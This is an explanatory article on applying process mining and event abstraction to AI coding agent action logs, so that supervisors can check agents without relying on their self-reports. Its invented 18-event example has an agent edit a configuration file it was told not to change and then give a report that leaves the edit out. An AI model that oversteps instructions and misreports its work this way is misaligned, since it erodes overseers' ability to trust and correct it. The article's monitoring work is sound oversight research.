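# Process mining and trace abstraction for making long AI agent action logs readable

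## Action logs, process mining and the problem of too much detail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It searches files, edits them, runs commands, and reads the result of each call before choosing the next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, executes the calls and records each one with its result in an action log. A run, meaning one execution of an agent on one task, can leave hundreds or thousands of entries in the log. Most people who give work to an agent instead read its self-report, a much shorter message in which the agent says what it did.

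Process mining is a field of data science that developed to address a similar problem in businesses. Business software records what happens to an order or an insurance claim in more detail than any manager can follow, and process mining turns these records into models of how the work was done. Event abstraction, one part of the field, groups small recorded events into the larger steps that a person would name. Applied to an agent's action log, it could produce a summary by a fixed procedure, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

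### What an action log contains

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, save a log of every session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 of these sessions from 43 developers. The two file formats differ, but both contain the same kinds of timestamped entries: session details such as the model's name, the user's messages, the model's reasoning (which both companies encrypt), the text the agent shows the user as it works, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tools' results.

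In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a stricter layout on behalf of JFrog, which sells release management software. Their log opens with a session identifier and the scaffold's name and version, followed by a timeline in which each event has its own identifier, kind and time. Each tool call produces two events linked by a shared identifier. The first records the arguments before the tool runs, and the second records the result afterwards. A logging program can get these events from hooks (notifications that the scaffold sends as it works), from the scaffold's own transcript, or by sitting between the model and its tools and copying whatever passes.

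*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging code determines the structure (the type of entry, the name of the model, which call belongs to which), while the contents are mostly free text that differs from task to task. A program can reliably count and compare the structured parts, but the contents need interpretation. Even a long log can lack what an investigator needs. Wang and colleagues do not count a logging method as recording inputs and results if it keeps only names, times and status codes. From such a log, an investigator could learn that an agent edited a file at 14:05, but not which file.

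The log is useful as a check on the agent because the agent did not compose it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) make this point in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* by comparing the plan, the final report and the log from a coding session. The agent writes the first two, and the scaffold writes the log. The log still contains some of the agent's wording, because the agent chooses the arguments of its calls, such as the message it attaches to a change. But the scaffold independently records that the call took place and what result came back. A log may also be incomplete. Kainan and Hershman want companies to sign their logs, but they concede that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, and cannot show that the record includes every relevant fact.

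Self-reports leave most of this out. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model reading only an agent's reports could answer 52.0% of questions about the state of the work, against 92.7% for a model with the full record. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLogs* that the pull request also does not show which files the agent read, which commands it ran, or how it responded when tests failed.

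The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data has 25 tool calls, which a patient person could read in one short sitting. But the mean is 101, and one session in a hundred has more than about 1,400. Richards and colleagues found an average of 45.6 calls across 635,886 sessions from GitHub. The number of calls also understates how much there is to read, since a single result may be a whole file or several screens of test output. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which presents a tool for drawing agent runs as graphs, reports an average of 35,664 lines and about three million characters per run across 3,973 runs on benchmark tasks. For one pairing of scaffold and model, the average was 144,587 lines.

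### An example with 18 events

In an invented run, a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the date bug in parser.py; do not change the configuration". The file parser.py holds the code that reads dates, utils.py holds helper functions, and settings.toml holds the configuration. The scaffold records 18 events.

| Event | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search the code | |
| 2 | read parser.py | |
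| 3 | read utils.py | |
| 4 | read parser.py | |
| 5 | create test_repro.py, a test that triggers the bug | |
| 6 | run test_repro.py | fails |
| 7 | edit parser.py | |
| 8 | run test_repro.py | fails |
| 9 | edit parser.py | |
| 10 | run test_repro.py | fails |
| 11 | edit settings.toml | |
| 12 | run test_repro.py | passes |
| 13 | run all tests | two fail |
| 14 | edit parser.py | |
| 15 | run all tests | pass |
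| 16 | delete test_repro.py | |
| 17 | commit (save the change to the project's history) | |
| 18 | push (upload it to the shared copy) | |

The agent then reports: "I fixed date parsing in parser.py. The full test suite passes."

Event 11 breaks the instruction, and the report does not mention it. The omission also matters for judging the report's first sentence, because the new test still failed after two edits to parser.py and passed straight after the edit to settings.toml. That order does not prove that the configuration change made the test pass, but it gives the developer a good reason to check. The report's second sentence is true. A developer who read only the report would probably accept the work.

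Can a mechanical summary of these 18 events be as easy to read as the agent's two sentences, and would its reader learn about event 11?

### Events, cases and process models

*Process Mining*, an introduction by van der Aalst, one of the field's founders, defines process mining as the systematic use of event data to improve operational processes. Research began in the late 1990s, and more than 40 commercial tools now exist. The introduction explains the basic terms with a fictional pizza kitchen. An event is one recorded entry, such as Mario adding cheese to pizza-57 at 18:27. The activity is the kind of work done, here "add cheese", and the case is the unit of work the event belongs to, here pizza-57. Events may have other attributes, such as the customer or the cost, but most methods need only the case, the activity and the time. An event log is a collection of events; the kitchen's log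 has 6,400, from 800 pizzas. A trace is the sequence of activity names in one case, ordered by time, such as "buy ingredients, create base, add cheese" and so on to "clean kitchen".

An agent's action log fits this scheme once someone decides what counts as a case. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats one session with a chat agent as a case. In a coding session the user may make several requests in a row (the mean in the data of Zhu and colleagues is 9.2, the median one), so a single request is often the more natural unit. If a cook buys ingredients for three pizzas in one trip and the analyst uses one case per pizza, the trip appears three times in the data, and events that belong to no pizza, like cleaning the kitchen, may be lost. Van der Aalst describes a newer format, the object-centric event log, in which an event can refer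 to any number of objects. In the 18-event run those objects could be files. Grouping by file would give settings.toml a very short history of its own, which would make event 11 easier to notice, but the search at event 1 would not belong to any group.

Process discovery builds a model from an event log. It takes a set of traces and produces a diagram of which activities can follow which, which may include choices, loops and parallel activities. Analysts use it to find out how work is actually done, rather than how the manual describes it. The log contains only examples of behaviour, so every discovery algorithm has to generalise from them. An algorithm may try to cover everything in the log or only the dominant pattern. The dominant pattern is often easy to cover, because in many processes about 20% of the distinct traces account for 80% of the cases. Van der Aalst warns against discarding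 the rest, because the unusual cases frequently contain most of the problems.

Conformance checking compares a model with a log. Fitness is the degree to which the model can replay what happened, and precision is the degree to which it rules out behaviour that never happened. If an algorithm discovered the model, a deviating case is an exception to the usual pattern, but if a person wrote the model as a rule, the deviation may be a violation. For example, a checker could catch event 11 as a violation of "Do not change the configuration", provided that somebody had first translated the rule into terms that occur in the log and told the checker that settings.toml is configuration.

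According to van der Aalst's *Foundations of Process Discovery*, most commercial tools begin with the simplest kind of model, the directly-follows graph. It has one node for each activity. An arrow runs from activity *a* to activity *b* if an event of type *b* came immediately after an event of type *a* in the same case, and the arrow is labelled with the number of times this happened. Suppose the activities in the 18-event run are actions without file names: search, read, create, run the new test, edit, run all tests, delete, commit and push. The graph then has nine nodes and twelve arrows. The most frequent transitions are from "run the new test" to "edit" and back, three times each way. The graph gives a fair impression of an agent trying things until a test passes, but it hides event 11 among the four events in the "edit" node. If the activities include file names, the graph grows to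 eleven nodes and fifteen arrows, and "edit settings.toml" gets its own node.

### Why detailed logs give unreadable models

Adding detail to the activity names preserved event 11 but made the graph larger. On real logs, added detail makes the graph grow steeply. *Event abstraction in process mining* (van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues, 2020) shows two models of how people use a website, both discovered automatically from the same clickstream, the record of every click. The model from the raw clicks is too tangled to use. For the other, an abstraction technique first grouped the clicks into the tasks visitors were carrying out, which produced a diagram that readers can follow.

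Their other example, a log of requests for compensation for concert tickets, shows the cause more clearly. Staff think of their work as activities such as "register request" and "check ticket". When Barbara registers a request, at a cost of 50, the information system stores three events: "reg_act_start", with a cost of 15 and no employee number; "opsi_pp_open", with the employee number 112AA12 and no cost; and "reg_act_end", with a cost of 35 and no employee number. An analyst has to combine all three and look up the number to learn who registered the request and what the work cost. Discovery on these events produces a diagram full of codes. Conformance checking does not work properly either, because a model with a box for "register request" contains nothing that corresponds to "opsi_pp_open".

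Agent logs have the same gap between what the software records and what people talk about. No event in the example is named "reproduce the bug", but any programmer would describe events 5 and 6 that way. A chat agent may ask for confirmation in many different wordings, so *Mining Workflow Graphs* has to translate each message into an activity before it can build a graph.

Process graphs also become tangled when activities can happen in any order. If a cook may add tomato, cheese and salami in any order, each exactly once, there are six ways to make the pizza. The directly-follows graph has arrows in both directions between every two toppings, so it also allows paths that add each topping ten times. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, van der Aalst (2019) simulated a process with only seven activities, some of them in parallel, and obtained 1,159 distinct traces from 10,000 cases.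 Two leading commercial tools turned these into graphs in which almost every activity had an arrow to almost every other. Practitioners call such diagrams spaghetti. Grouping events into larger steps removes some of the disorder when the variation lies inside a group, but not when the order of the larger steps varies.

Van Zelst and colleagues consider it naive to keep only the frequent events, because this typically yields models that fit the data very loosely. It can also hide important events. Suppose that a filter removes every activity that occurs only once, with file names counted as part of the activity. In the example, 11 of the 18 events remain: the readings of parser.py, the edits to it, and the two kinds of test run. The filter removes event 11, so event 10 now stands directly before event 12, and a reader sees a test fail and then pass on the next attempt with no edit in between.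 A violation of an instruction is likely to be rare within a run, so frequency is a poor guide to what a supervisor needs to know.

### Event abstraction

Van Zelst and colleagues define event abstraction as a mapping from a sequence of fine-grained events to a sequence of coarser ones. The new sequence is normally no longer than the original and should be much shorter or simpler. Filtering also shortens a sequence, but it deletes events. Abstraction groups them, so a reader can still inspect the original events if the software keeps the link from each group to its members.

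Someone abstracting the example by hand might divide it into these steps: find the fault (events 1–4), reproduce the bug (5–6), fix the parser (7–12), repair the failures elsewhere (13–15), and clean up and publish (16–18). Here *s* has 18 elements and *a*(*s*) has five. A developer could read the five steps as quickly as the agent's report and would learn more about how the work was done. But event 11 is hidden again, this time under the heading "fix the parser". The heading "change parser.py and settings.toml until the new test passes" would cover the same events and make the breach obvious. So even an abstraction with sensible groups can hide something the developer needs to know.

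Supervised techniques for producing such groups rely on a person to indicate what counts as a step, by supplying a model of the process, a list of possible activities, or some traces that an expert has already labelled. Unsupervised techniques use only the log and look for patterns in it, such as recurring sequences. Van Zelst and colleagues review 21 techniques, seven of them unsupervised. They note that a recurring pattern may not correspond to an activity that anyone would recognise, and that the models and labels supervised techniques need may not exist, especially when the analyst is using process mining to find out what the process is. The lack of a model is somewhat less of a problem for coding agents, because programmers already share a rough idea of how to fix a bug.

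Techniques also differ in whether the events of a step must be contiguous, forming an unbroken stretch of the log, or can be interleaved with events from other steps. The five groups above are all contiguous, and the last is a little forced. Deleting test_repro.py at event 16 belongs with creating it at event 5, as the end of the same temporary test, but ten other events lie between them. A technique that allows interleaving could group the two and show that the agent removed what it had added, but the summary would no longer be in chronological order.

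Techniques also differ in whether a type of event can belong to more than one activity. In the simplest ones it can't, so "reg_act_start" always means that someone is registering a request. Most of the recent techniques in the review let a type belong to several activities and use the context to decide which one applies. This flexibility is almost indispensable for agent logs. Zhu and colleagues observed more than 80 different tools, but each of the two agents made over 80% of its calls with just three. In Claude Code, those three run commands, read files and edit files. "Edit" can mean repairing the fault, as at event 7, or changing the configuration, as at event 11, and a technique that ties each type to a single activity has to give both the same name.

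Nearly all the techniques assign each event to at most one step, even if they allow its type to belong to several. This is a problem for event 13, the full test run. It completes the check on the first fix, and its two failures begin the next round of repair, but it can appear in only one of the two groups.

The remaining dimensions of the review's seven-dimension taxonomy are whether a technique returns a single answer or a set of probabilities, whether it can take continuous data such as sensor readings, and whether it uses attributes beyond the order of events. Most of the techniques ignore those attributes. Ignoring them in agent logs would lose useful information, because the file path distinguishes event 11 from the edits around it, and the test results make the sequence intelligible. Van Zelst and colleagues doubt that anyone will develop a technique that works in every domain, and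 expect most new ones to suit particular kinds of data.

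## Turning raw tool calls into comparable actions

Grouping events into steps works only if the same kind of work always has the same name. Raw agent logs don't meet this condition. One agent reads parser.py with a tool called Read, another runs `cat parser.py` in a shell, and a third prints part of the file with `sed -n '40,80p' parser.py`. A program that compares names would count these as three different activities. The first stage therefore rewrites each event as a canonical action, which has a type from a short list shared across tools and scaffolds (here "read file") and usually a target (here parser.py).

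### From each scaffold's format to one list of calls

The work begins with an adapter, a small program that reads one scaffold's log format. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceProbe, an analysis tool with adapters for Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. Each adapter produces a list of steps in the same format, with each step's role, tool calls, timing, resource use and error status. The adapters also even out differences in how the scaffolds divide up their logs. For example, Claude Code may spread one model response over several log entries, while OpenCode stores comparable information in one place.

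Scaffolds would not need separate adapters if they all wrote logs in the same format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software emits as it runs. It calls one timed operation a span, and the spans of one request form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations such as "invoke_agent", "execute_tool" and "chat", with attributes that identify the agent and the conversation. OpenTelemetry also has attributes for a tool call's identifier and arguments. Recording the chat history, which can include tool results, is opt-in because the history is likely to contain personal data. The conventions are still in "development" status, so the names may change.

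SAP, a business software company, plans a commercial tool for turning such traces into event logs, which it describes in a technical documentation page, *Agent Behavior Mining*. An administrator switches on mining for a type of agent, and a connector in Signavio Process Intelligence, SAP's process mining product, converts the agent's OpenTelemetry traces into an event log. Another pipeline then loads the log for analysis on standard dashboards. The tool is not yet generally available, and it will at first cover only agents built with SAP's Joule Studio 2.0. SAP also warns that personal data may reach the log even after anonymisation.

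*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at SAP, presents a data model for such logs with six types of event: a user's prompt, the start and the finish of an agent's work, a call to the language model, a tool execution, and a transfer to another agent. In their example, a customer of a simulated coffee shop asks for an espresso for Max. The log records the prompt, the start of the "Order Agent" three milliseconds later, a model call that took 691 milliseconds, and a call to the tool "process_order" with the order in its arguments. The format follows XES, the established standard for event logs, so existing process mining software can open it. The researchers used 371 such conversations to draw a directly-follows graph and find cases in which the Order Agent had skipped the tool "calculate_total".

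This works because "process_order" is a name that a manager would understand. A coding agent does much of its work through a single tool called "bash", so the same conversion would produce a log that repeats "execute_tool bash" throughout. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) instead derives names by grouping model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an agent. That separates agents with different roles, but a coding agent that searches, edits and tests under one system prompt would still have one name for all three activities.

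### Why the shell is the hard part

A shell is a program that executes typed commands, and bash is a common one. An agent can do almost anything through it, including the jobs for which it has dedicated tools. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, parsed 143,209 runs and measured how the agents changed files. Part of their result, as shares of all the edits that the parser recognised, is:

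| Model and scaffold | Editing tool | Shell redirection | Inline Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 92.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in a generic scaffold | 37.0% | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 30.9% | 7.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in a generic scaffold | 0.5% | 14.9% | 69.0% |

An analyst who ignored shell commands would still find most of Claude Code's edits but would miss nearly all of GPT-5.5's edits in the generic scaffold.

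To see what a parser has to do, imagine that the agent in the 18-event run had combined events 11 and 12 in one call:

`sed -i 's/day_first = false/day_first = true/' settings.toml && pytest -q test_repro.py`

The parser first splits the line at `&&`, which tells the shell to run the second command if the first succeeds. *Graphectory Viewer* does this with bashlex, a library that follows bash's grammar, because a plain text search would also split the line at any `&&` inside quotation marks. Next, the parser looks at the first word of each part. `pytest` runs tests, but the effect of `sed` depends on its options, since `sed -n` prints lines and `sed -i` changes the file. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* that `cat`, `grep` and `echo`, which normally only display text, can also create or overwrite a file if the agent redirects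 their output with `>`. Finally, the parser picks out the paths, producing two canonical actions, "edit settings.toml" and "run test_repro.py". A parser that gave the whole call a single label might choose "run test", and the forbidden edit would be lost before grouping. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser assigns one primary operation to each call, but it also keeps an ordered list of the operations inside.

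The actions split from one call share a single result, because the shell returns one exit status (a number, with zero for success) for the whole line. If the line above fails, an analyst cannot tell from the status alone whether the edit or the test went wrong. With `pytest | tail -20`, which shows only the last 20 lines of the test output, bash by default returns the status of `tail`, so a run with failing tests looks like a success. To determine whether tests passed, a parser has to read the printed output as well.

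Edits made with inline Python are harder still to detect, because they are hidden in a program. A simple pattern can find `open("settings.toml", "w")`, but not a path that the program assembles from pieces. Checking the files themselves is more reliable. The scaffold in *SWE-MILE* (2026) infers searches and reads from the text of shell commands, but it detects edits by comparing hashes of the repository (short fingerprints of its contents) before and after each call. This catches any lasting change to the repository, whatever command made it. However, the scaffold has to compute the hashes during the run, so an analyst cannot add them to an old log. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the shell tool's description, which the model sees, states that the tool does not track which files a command touched.

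Badertdinov and Golubev tested their parser on 500 calls against labels from six language models, counting a label as correct if at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched 82.4% of operation types, 77.0% of file roles (test file or other file) and 68.8% of change types (create, edit or delete). They chose the sample to include enough rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser may do better on an ordinary log. However, the reference labels came from models, which may share the same mistakes. The weaker results on file roles and change types are worrying for a supervisor, because a breach like event 11 depends on which file the agent changed and how.

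The rules also need updating. In the generic scaffold, the share of reads that used `sed -n` rose from 6.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 57.7% with Opus 5, so a parser that recognised only `cat` would have lost much of its accuracy within a few model releases.

Even with such errors, a shared vocabulary lets researchers make comparisons that raw logs do not. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and solved almost the same share of tasks. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of behaviour, such as the number of actions or test runs. When they split one agent's runs in half and compared the halves, the halves differed on at least two measures in only 6.4% of the splits.

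### Types, targets and effects

TraceProbe has nine action types: file read, file write, search, command, plan, navigate, fetch, sub-agent spawn (starting another agent on part of the task) and reason. An action's target is the detail used to compare it with other actions of the same type. For a file action, the target is the path relative to the project's top folder, so `/home/ana/app/parser.py` on one computer and `/workspace/parser.py` on another both become `parser.py`. For other actions, it may be a command, a search query, a search scope or a summary of a plan.

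Shu and colleagues then add an effect label, which records what became of the action:

| Effect | Rule |
|---|---|
| survived | a write that persists to the end of the run |
| reverted | a write that a later write to the same file overwrites |
| failed | an action that did not succeed |
| justified | a read or search of a task-relevant file, or a command that checks the work |
| off-anchor | a successful read or search outside the task-relevant files |
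| recorded | a successful plan update, navigation, fetch or sub-agent spawn |
| reasoning | a step that contains only reasoning |

The labeling uses no language model, so the same log always gets the same labels, and anyone who doubts a label can check the rule. TraceProbe can also use a model to produce finer labels, but Shu and colleagues keep those out of their main results. The rules need a list of task-relevant files. On a benchmark, TraceProbe uses the files that the reference solution changed, which it calls the anchor set. Ordinary work has no reference solution, so TraceProbe can instead use the files in which the agent's own writes survived, along with references in tests and imports.

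Labelling the 18-event run requires assuming that each edit to parser.py overwrote the previous one, that parser.py imports utils.py, and that a test run with failures counts as failed. The rules do not cover deletions or successful commands that check nothing, so the table treats the deletion at event 16 as undoing event 5 and labels events 16 to 18 "recorded", the nearest available label.

| Event | Type | Target | Effect |
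|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | whole project | justified |
| 2 | file read | parser.py | justified |
| 3 | file read | utils.py | justified |
| 4 | file read | parser.py | justified |
| 5 | file write | test_repro.py | reverted |
| 6 | command | run test_repro.py | failed |
| 7 | file write | parser.py | reverted |
| 8 | command | run test_repro.py | failed |
| 9 | file write | parser.py | reverted |
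| 10 | command | run test_repro.py | failed |
| 11 | file write | settings.toml | survived |
| 12 | command | run test_repro.py | justified |
| 13 | command | run all tests | failed |
| 14 | file write | parser.py | survived |
| 15 | command | run all tests | justified |
| 16 | command | delete test_repro.py | recorded |
| 17 | command | commit | recorded |
| 18 | command | push | recorded |

Only two writes survived, one to settings.toml and one to parser.py. A developer who asked for the surviving writes would get a two-line list and quickly find the forbidden change. Filtering by effect therefore shows event 11, which filtering by frequency removed. The method would miss the forbidden change if the agent had restored the configuration file after getting its passing test, because the write would then be labeled "reverted".

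Shu and colleagues say that the labels describe what happened, not whether it was correct, though the names can suggest otherwise. Event 6 is labeled "failed" even though the agent wrote the test in order to see it fail. "Justified" does not mean that the agent had permission. Without a reference solution, settings.toml counts as a task-relevant file because the agent changed it, so if the agent had read the file first, that read would have been "justified" too.

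They applied the labels to 2,500 runs, covering 500 benchmark tasks with five combinations of scaffold and model. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, 36.2% of the actions in the median run were surviving writes and 8.0% had failed. With the same model in OpenCode, 16.7% were surviving writes and 17.6% had failed. A developer can use figures like these to see that a change of scaffold altered how an agent works, even if the agent solves a similar number of tasks.

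The rule for successful checks probably misses many of them. TraceProbe found a passing validation command in only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs, depending on the combination, although the agents solved 64% to 78% of the tasks. Agents this capable seem unlikely to have seen a test pass so rarely.

### How much detail belongs in an action's name

Most process mining methods compare events by a single name, so someone has to decide which of these columns go into it. Event 11 gets the same name as events 7 and 9 if the name is only the type, as in the directly-follows graph of the 18-event run, but a different name if the target is included. The type alone gives four names for the 18 events, type and target give 11, and adding the effect gives 14, so few names repeat.

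Repetition matters because methods that find steps automatically look for repeated sequences of actions. Liu and colleagues identify each action by its type and arguments, which is close to the detailed end of the scale. When *Graphectory Viewer* merged identical actions in runs represented this way, the graphs shrank by only 14.7% on average. Most actions in a run were therefore unique, so these methods would find few repeated sequences.

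A compromise is to replace the path with the file's role. The choice of roles determines what stays visible. Badertdinov and Golubev distinguish test files from all other files, which suits their study of testing habits but puts settings.toml in the same class as parser.py. If an analyst adds a third role for configuration files, event 11 becomes "edit configuration" while the edits to parser.py share the name "edit source". The vocabulary stays small and works across projects with different file names. But it reveals only the kinds of violations that somebody anticipated when choosing the roles. If the developer had said "do not change utils.py", an edit to that file would also be named "edit source", and the analyst could not see the violation.

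An event log can keep the full path as an attribute beside the name. Vu and colleagues give each event both a technical type and a readable name for this purpose. An analyst can then group events by the coarse name and still search the attributes for settings.toml, but a reader who sees only the grouped version won't know there is anything to search for.

### Choosing the case

The actions also have to be sorted into cases. The obvious choice is one case per run or conversation, which is easy to do with OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier if the software records it. Vu and colleagues treat each conversation as a case, which assumes that every message concerns the user's original request. If the user asks for a bug fix and then for a new feature, their model cannot split the case, and the graph gains an arrow from the last action on the bug to the first action on the feature.

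Starting a new case at every user message removes that arrow, but it also splits any request that spans several messages. If the user writes "You forgot the tests", a program that uses only message boundaries will put the tests in a different case from the code they check.

Choosing a case is harder when sub-agents work in parallel. For example, a main agent might ask sub-agent A to fix parser.py and sub-agent B to update README.md. A edits parser.py, B edits README.md, and then A runs the tests. If the whole run is one case, the directly-follows graph has an arrow from "edit README.md" to "run tests", which wrongly suggests that the tests checked the documentation. Giving each sub-agent its own case removes that arrow, but if the main agent later runs all the tests on both changes, that event belongs to both pieces of work. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative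 Processes* (2026) gives the standard names for these distortions: divergence, when unrelated events are interleaved in one case, and convergence, when one event is copied into several cases.

Sometimes the analyst must first combine several logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. If the agents passed along a shared trace identifier, the analyst could match the entries directly.

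### Linking one event to several objects

An object-centric event log removes the need to choose a single case. In *EHHN* (2026), such a log has a set of events *E*, a set of objects *O*, and a function obj that assigns to each event *e* a non-empty subset obj(*e*) of *O*. The trace of an object *o* is the sequence of all events *e* for which *o* is in obj(*e*), ordered by time, with a fixed index to break ties. An event can be in many traces, but the log stores it only once.

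In the example with two sub-agents, the objects could be the two subtasks. The edit to README.md belongs to one subtask and A's test run belongs to the other, so neither trace contains the false sequence. The final test run belongs to both subtasks, so it appears in both traces but still counts as one test run. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) describes the corresponding diagram, the object-centric directly-follows graph, which extends the ordinary graph to several interacting objects.

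For the 18-event run, the objects could be the user's request and the four files:

| Object | Events in its trace |
|---|---|
| the request | 1–18 |
| parser.py | 2, 4, 7, 9, 14, 17, 18 |
| utils.py | 3 |
| settings.toml | 11, 17, 18 |
| test_repro.py | 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 |

The search at event 1, which could not be included when grouping by file, now belongs to the request. The trace of test_repro.py runs without interruption from the file's creation to its deletion. The trace of settings.toml is "edit, commit, push", from which the developer can see that the agent changed the configuration and uploaded the change to the shared copy. To build that trace, the converter needs a list of the files in the commit. The text of the command may not include one, in which case the converter would have to look in the repository's history.

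Much process mining software is still built for one case per event, so analysts often "flatten" an object-centric log by picking one type of object as the case, which brings back the distortions of a single-case log. Vu and colleagues chose the single-case format XES because many tools support it. They expect an object-centric format to suit systems with many agents working at once, but leave it for later work.

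### What happens inside one call

None of these methods can recover information the log never contained. When an agent runs `python fix_dates.py`, the log has one event with the command, the printed output and an exit status, though the script may have changed 40 files. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the run, the log also contains its text. An analyst can then read what the script was able to do, but not necessarily what it did, since that can depend on the files it found. If the script was already part of the project, the log may not contain its text.

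Comparing the repository before and after the call shows only the net change. If a script edited settings.toml, ran the test and restored the original file, the two fingerprints would be identical. The fingerprints also miss changes to files elsewhere on the computer and any data the script sent over the network. Vu and colleagues describe a similar limit for the language model, whose work within one call appears as a single event no matter how many stages of reasoning it involved.

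This gap may be growing. On the same 110 tasks in the generic scaffold, Badertdinov and Golubev counted an average of 24.4 actions per run for GPT-5.4 and 12.8 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits through inline Python. Shorter logs are quicker to read, but each entry may cover more work that the log doesn't record separately. For a call like `python fix_dates.py`, a careful mapping would label the action "run script" and mark the files it changed as unknown, so that later stages don't treat the missing record as evidence that no files changed.

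## Finding steps from repetition, timing and context

Once calls from different tools share a vocabulary, a program can look for groups among them. Some methods do this without labelled examples or a process model. They use recurring sequences, actions that tend to occur near each other, pauses between bursts of activity, or small process fragments that appear in many places in the log.

Most of these methods need many traces. In the 18-event run, events 5 and 6, which reproduce the bug, occur together only once, so a method based on repetition has no basis for grouping them. In a log of a thousand bug fixes, the same pair might occur hundreds of times.

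### Repeated sequences

A DNA sequence that recurs within a gene or across genes often has a biological function. In *When Process Mining Meets Bioinformatics*, Bose and van der Aalst (2011) similarly assume that a sequence of activities that keeps recurring in event logs probably does something that matters to the process. They use two kinds of pattern, which they brought into process mining in 2009.

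A tandem array is a sequence that occurs two or more times in immediate succession, such as "edit, test, edit, test". It usually comes from a loop in the process. A maximal repeat is a sequence that occurs in at least two places, possibly far apart or in different traces, and whose copies would no longer match if extended in either direction. Li, Bose and van der Aalst give the trace abxcdxefxgdyedxeh as an example in *Mining Context-Dependent and Interactive Business Process Maps using Execution Patterns*. The sequence "dxe" begins at positions 5 and 14. It is a maximal repeat because the letters on both sides differ, with c and f around the first copy and e and h around the second. To find repeats across traces, the software joins all the traces into one long sequence, with a marker at each join, and searches it with a suffix tree, an index that keeps the search time proportional to the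 length of the log.

The software can now replace each chosen pattern with one abstract activity. In an example by Bose and van der Aalst, this turns the 12-event trace "s a m f g h l h i k q e" into "X Y Y q e", where X stands for "s a m", the opening of all ten traces in the log.

If events are named only by action type, events 7 to 12 of the 18-event run are "edit, run the new test" repeated three times. A program can write them as one entry with a count of three, and do the same for the three readings at events 2 to 4. This shortens the run to 11 entries but hides the forbidden edit, event 11, in the third pass of a loop. If the names include the file, the loop ends after two passes because event 11 edits a different file. "Edit settings.toml" then gets its own entry. The three readings also stay separate, so the run has 15 entries.

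Including the test result instead of the file makes the outcome depend on where the loop starts. Events 7 to 10 are "edit, failing test" twice, which leaves out event 11, but events 6 to 11 are "failing test, edit" three times, which includes it. Both are valid tandem arrays, and a program that reads from left to right and takes the first one it finds would choose events 6 to 11, which hides the breach.

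| Names contain | Tandem array | Events | Entries left | Event 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type | edit, run new test (×3) | 7–12 | 11 | in the loop |
| type and file | edit parser.py, run test_repro.py (×2) | 7–10 | 15 | separate |
| type and result | edit, failing test (×2) | 7–10 | 13 | separate |
| type and result | failing test, edit (×3) | 6–11 | 11 | in the loop |

Overlaps cause a related problem for maximal repeats. The longest maximal repeat of action types in the run is "test, edit, test, edit, test". Its two copies cover events 6 to 10 and 8 to 12, so they share three events. Li and colleagues offer counts that exclude overlapping copies. They also treat all patterns with the same alphabet, meaning the same set of activities, as variants of one step. "Edit, test" and "test, edit" would therefore get the same name, but the program must still determine which events each copy covers.

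To help an analyst choose among patterns, Li and colleagues compute a score called conservedness:

conservedness = (*n* / *μ*) × (1 − *σ* / *μ*) × 100%

Here *n* is the number of non-overlapping occurrences of the pattern, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of how often its activities occur in the log. If "d, x, e" occurs 100 times and each activity also occurs 100 times, the score is 100%, because the activities occur only within the pattern. If the analyst adds an activity f to the pattern, and both f and the larger pattern occur 60 times, the score falls to 51%. This measure may work poorly on agent logs. Agents read and edit files in nearly every kind of work, so even a meaningful pattern that contains "read" or "edit" would tend to score low.

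Li and colleagues tried the method on 210 cases from a Dutch agency that rents out houses, with 6,100 events and 74 kinds of activity. They chose 17 abstract activities, searched the shortened log for patterns again, and ended with a map of 14 activities. One of them, "Prepare Allocation", combines four activities and has a conservedness of 93%. They conclude that the map is easier to understand than the original model and no less precise, but they didn't measure either in the case study.

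Two features of the rewriting would be risky in an agent log. First, it removes every activity outside the chosen patterns, on the grounds that the analyst considers it irrelevant. An analyst who picked the frequent patterns in the 18-event run would lose event 11 if its name included the file. Second, it recognises a pattern even when another event interrupts it, and moves the interrupting event out of the way. Suppose the pattern is "edit parser.py, run the test" and the agent edits parser.py, edits settings.toml and runs the test. Even if the analyst kept the settings edit, the rewritten log would place it after the test, and a reader would conclude that the change to parser.py had been enough to make the test pass.

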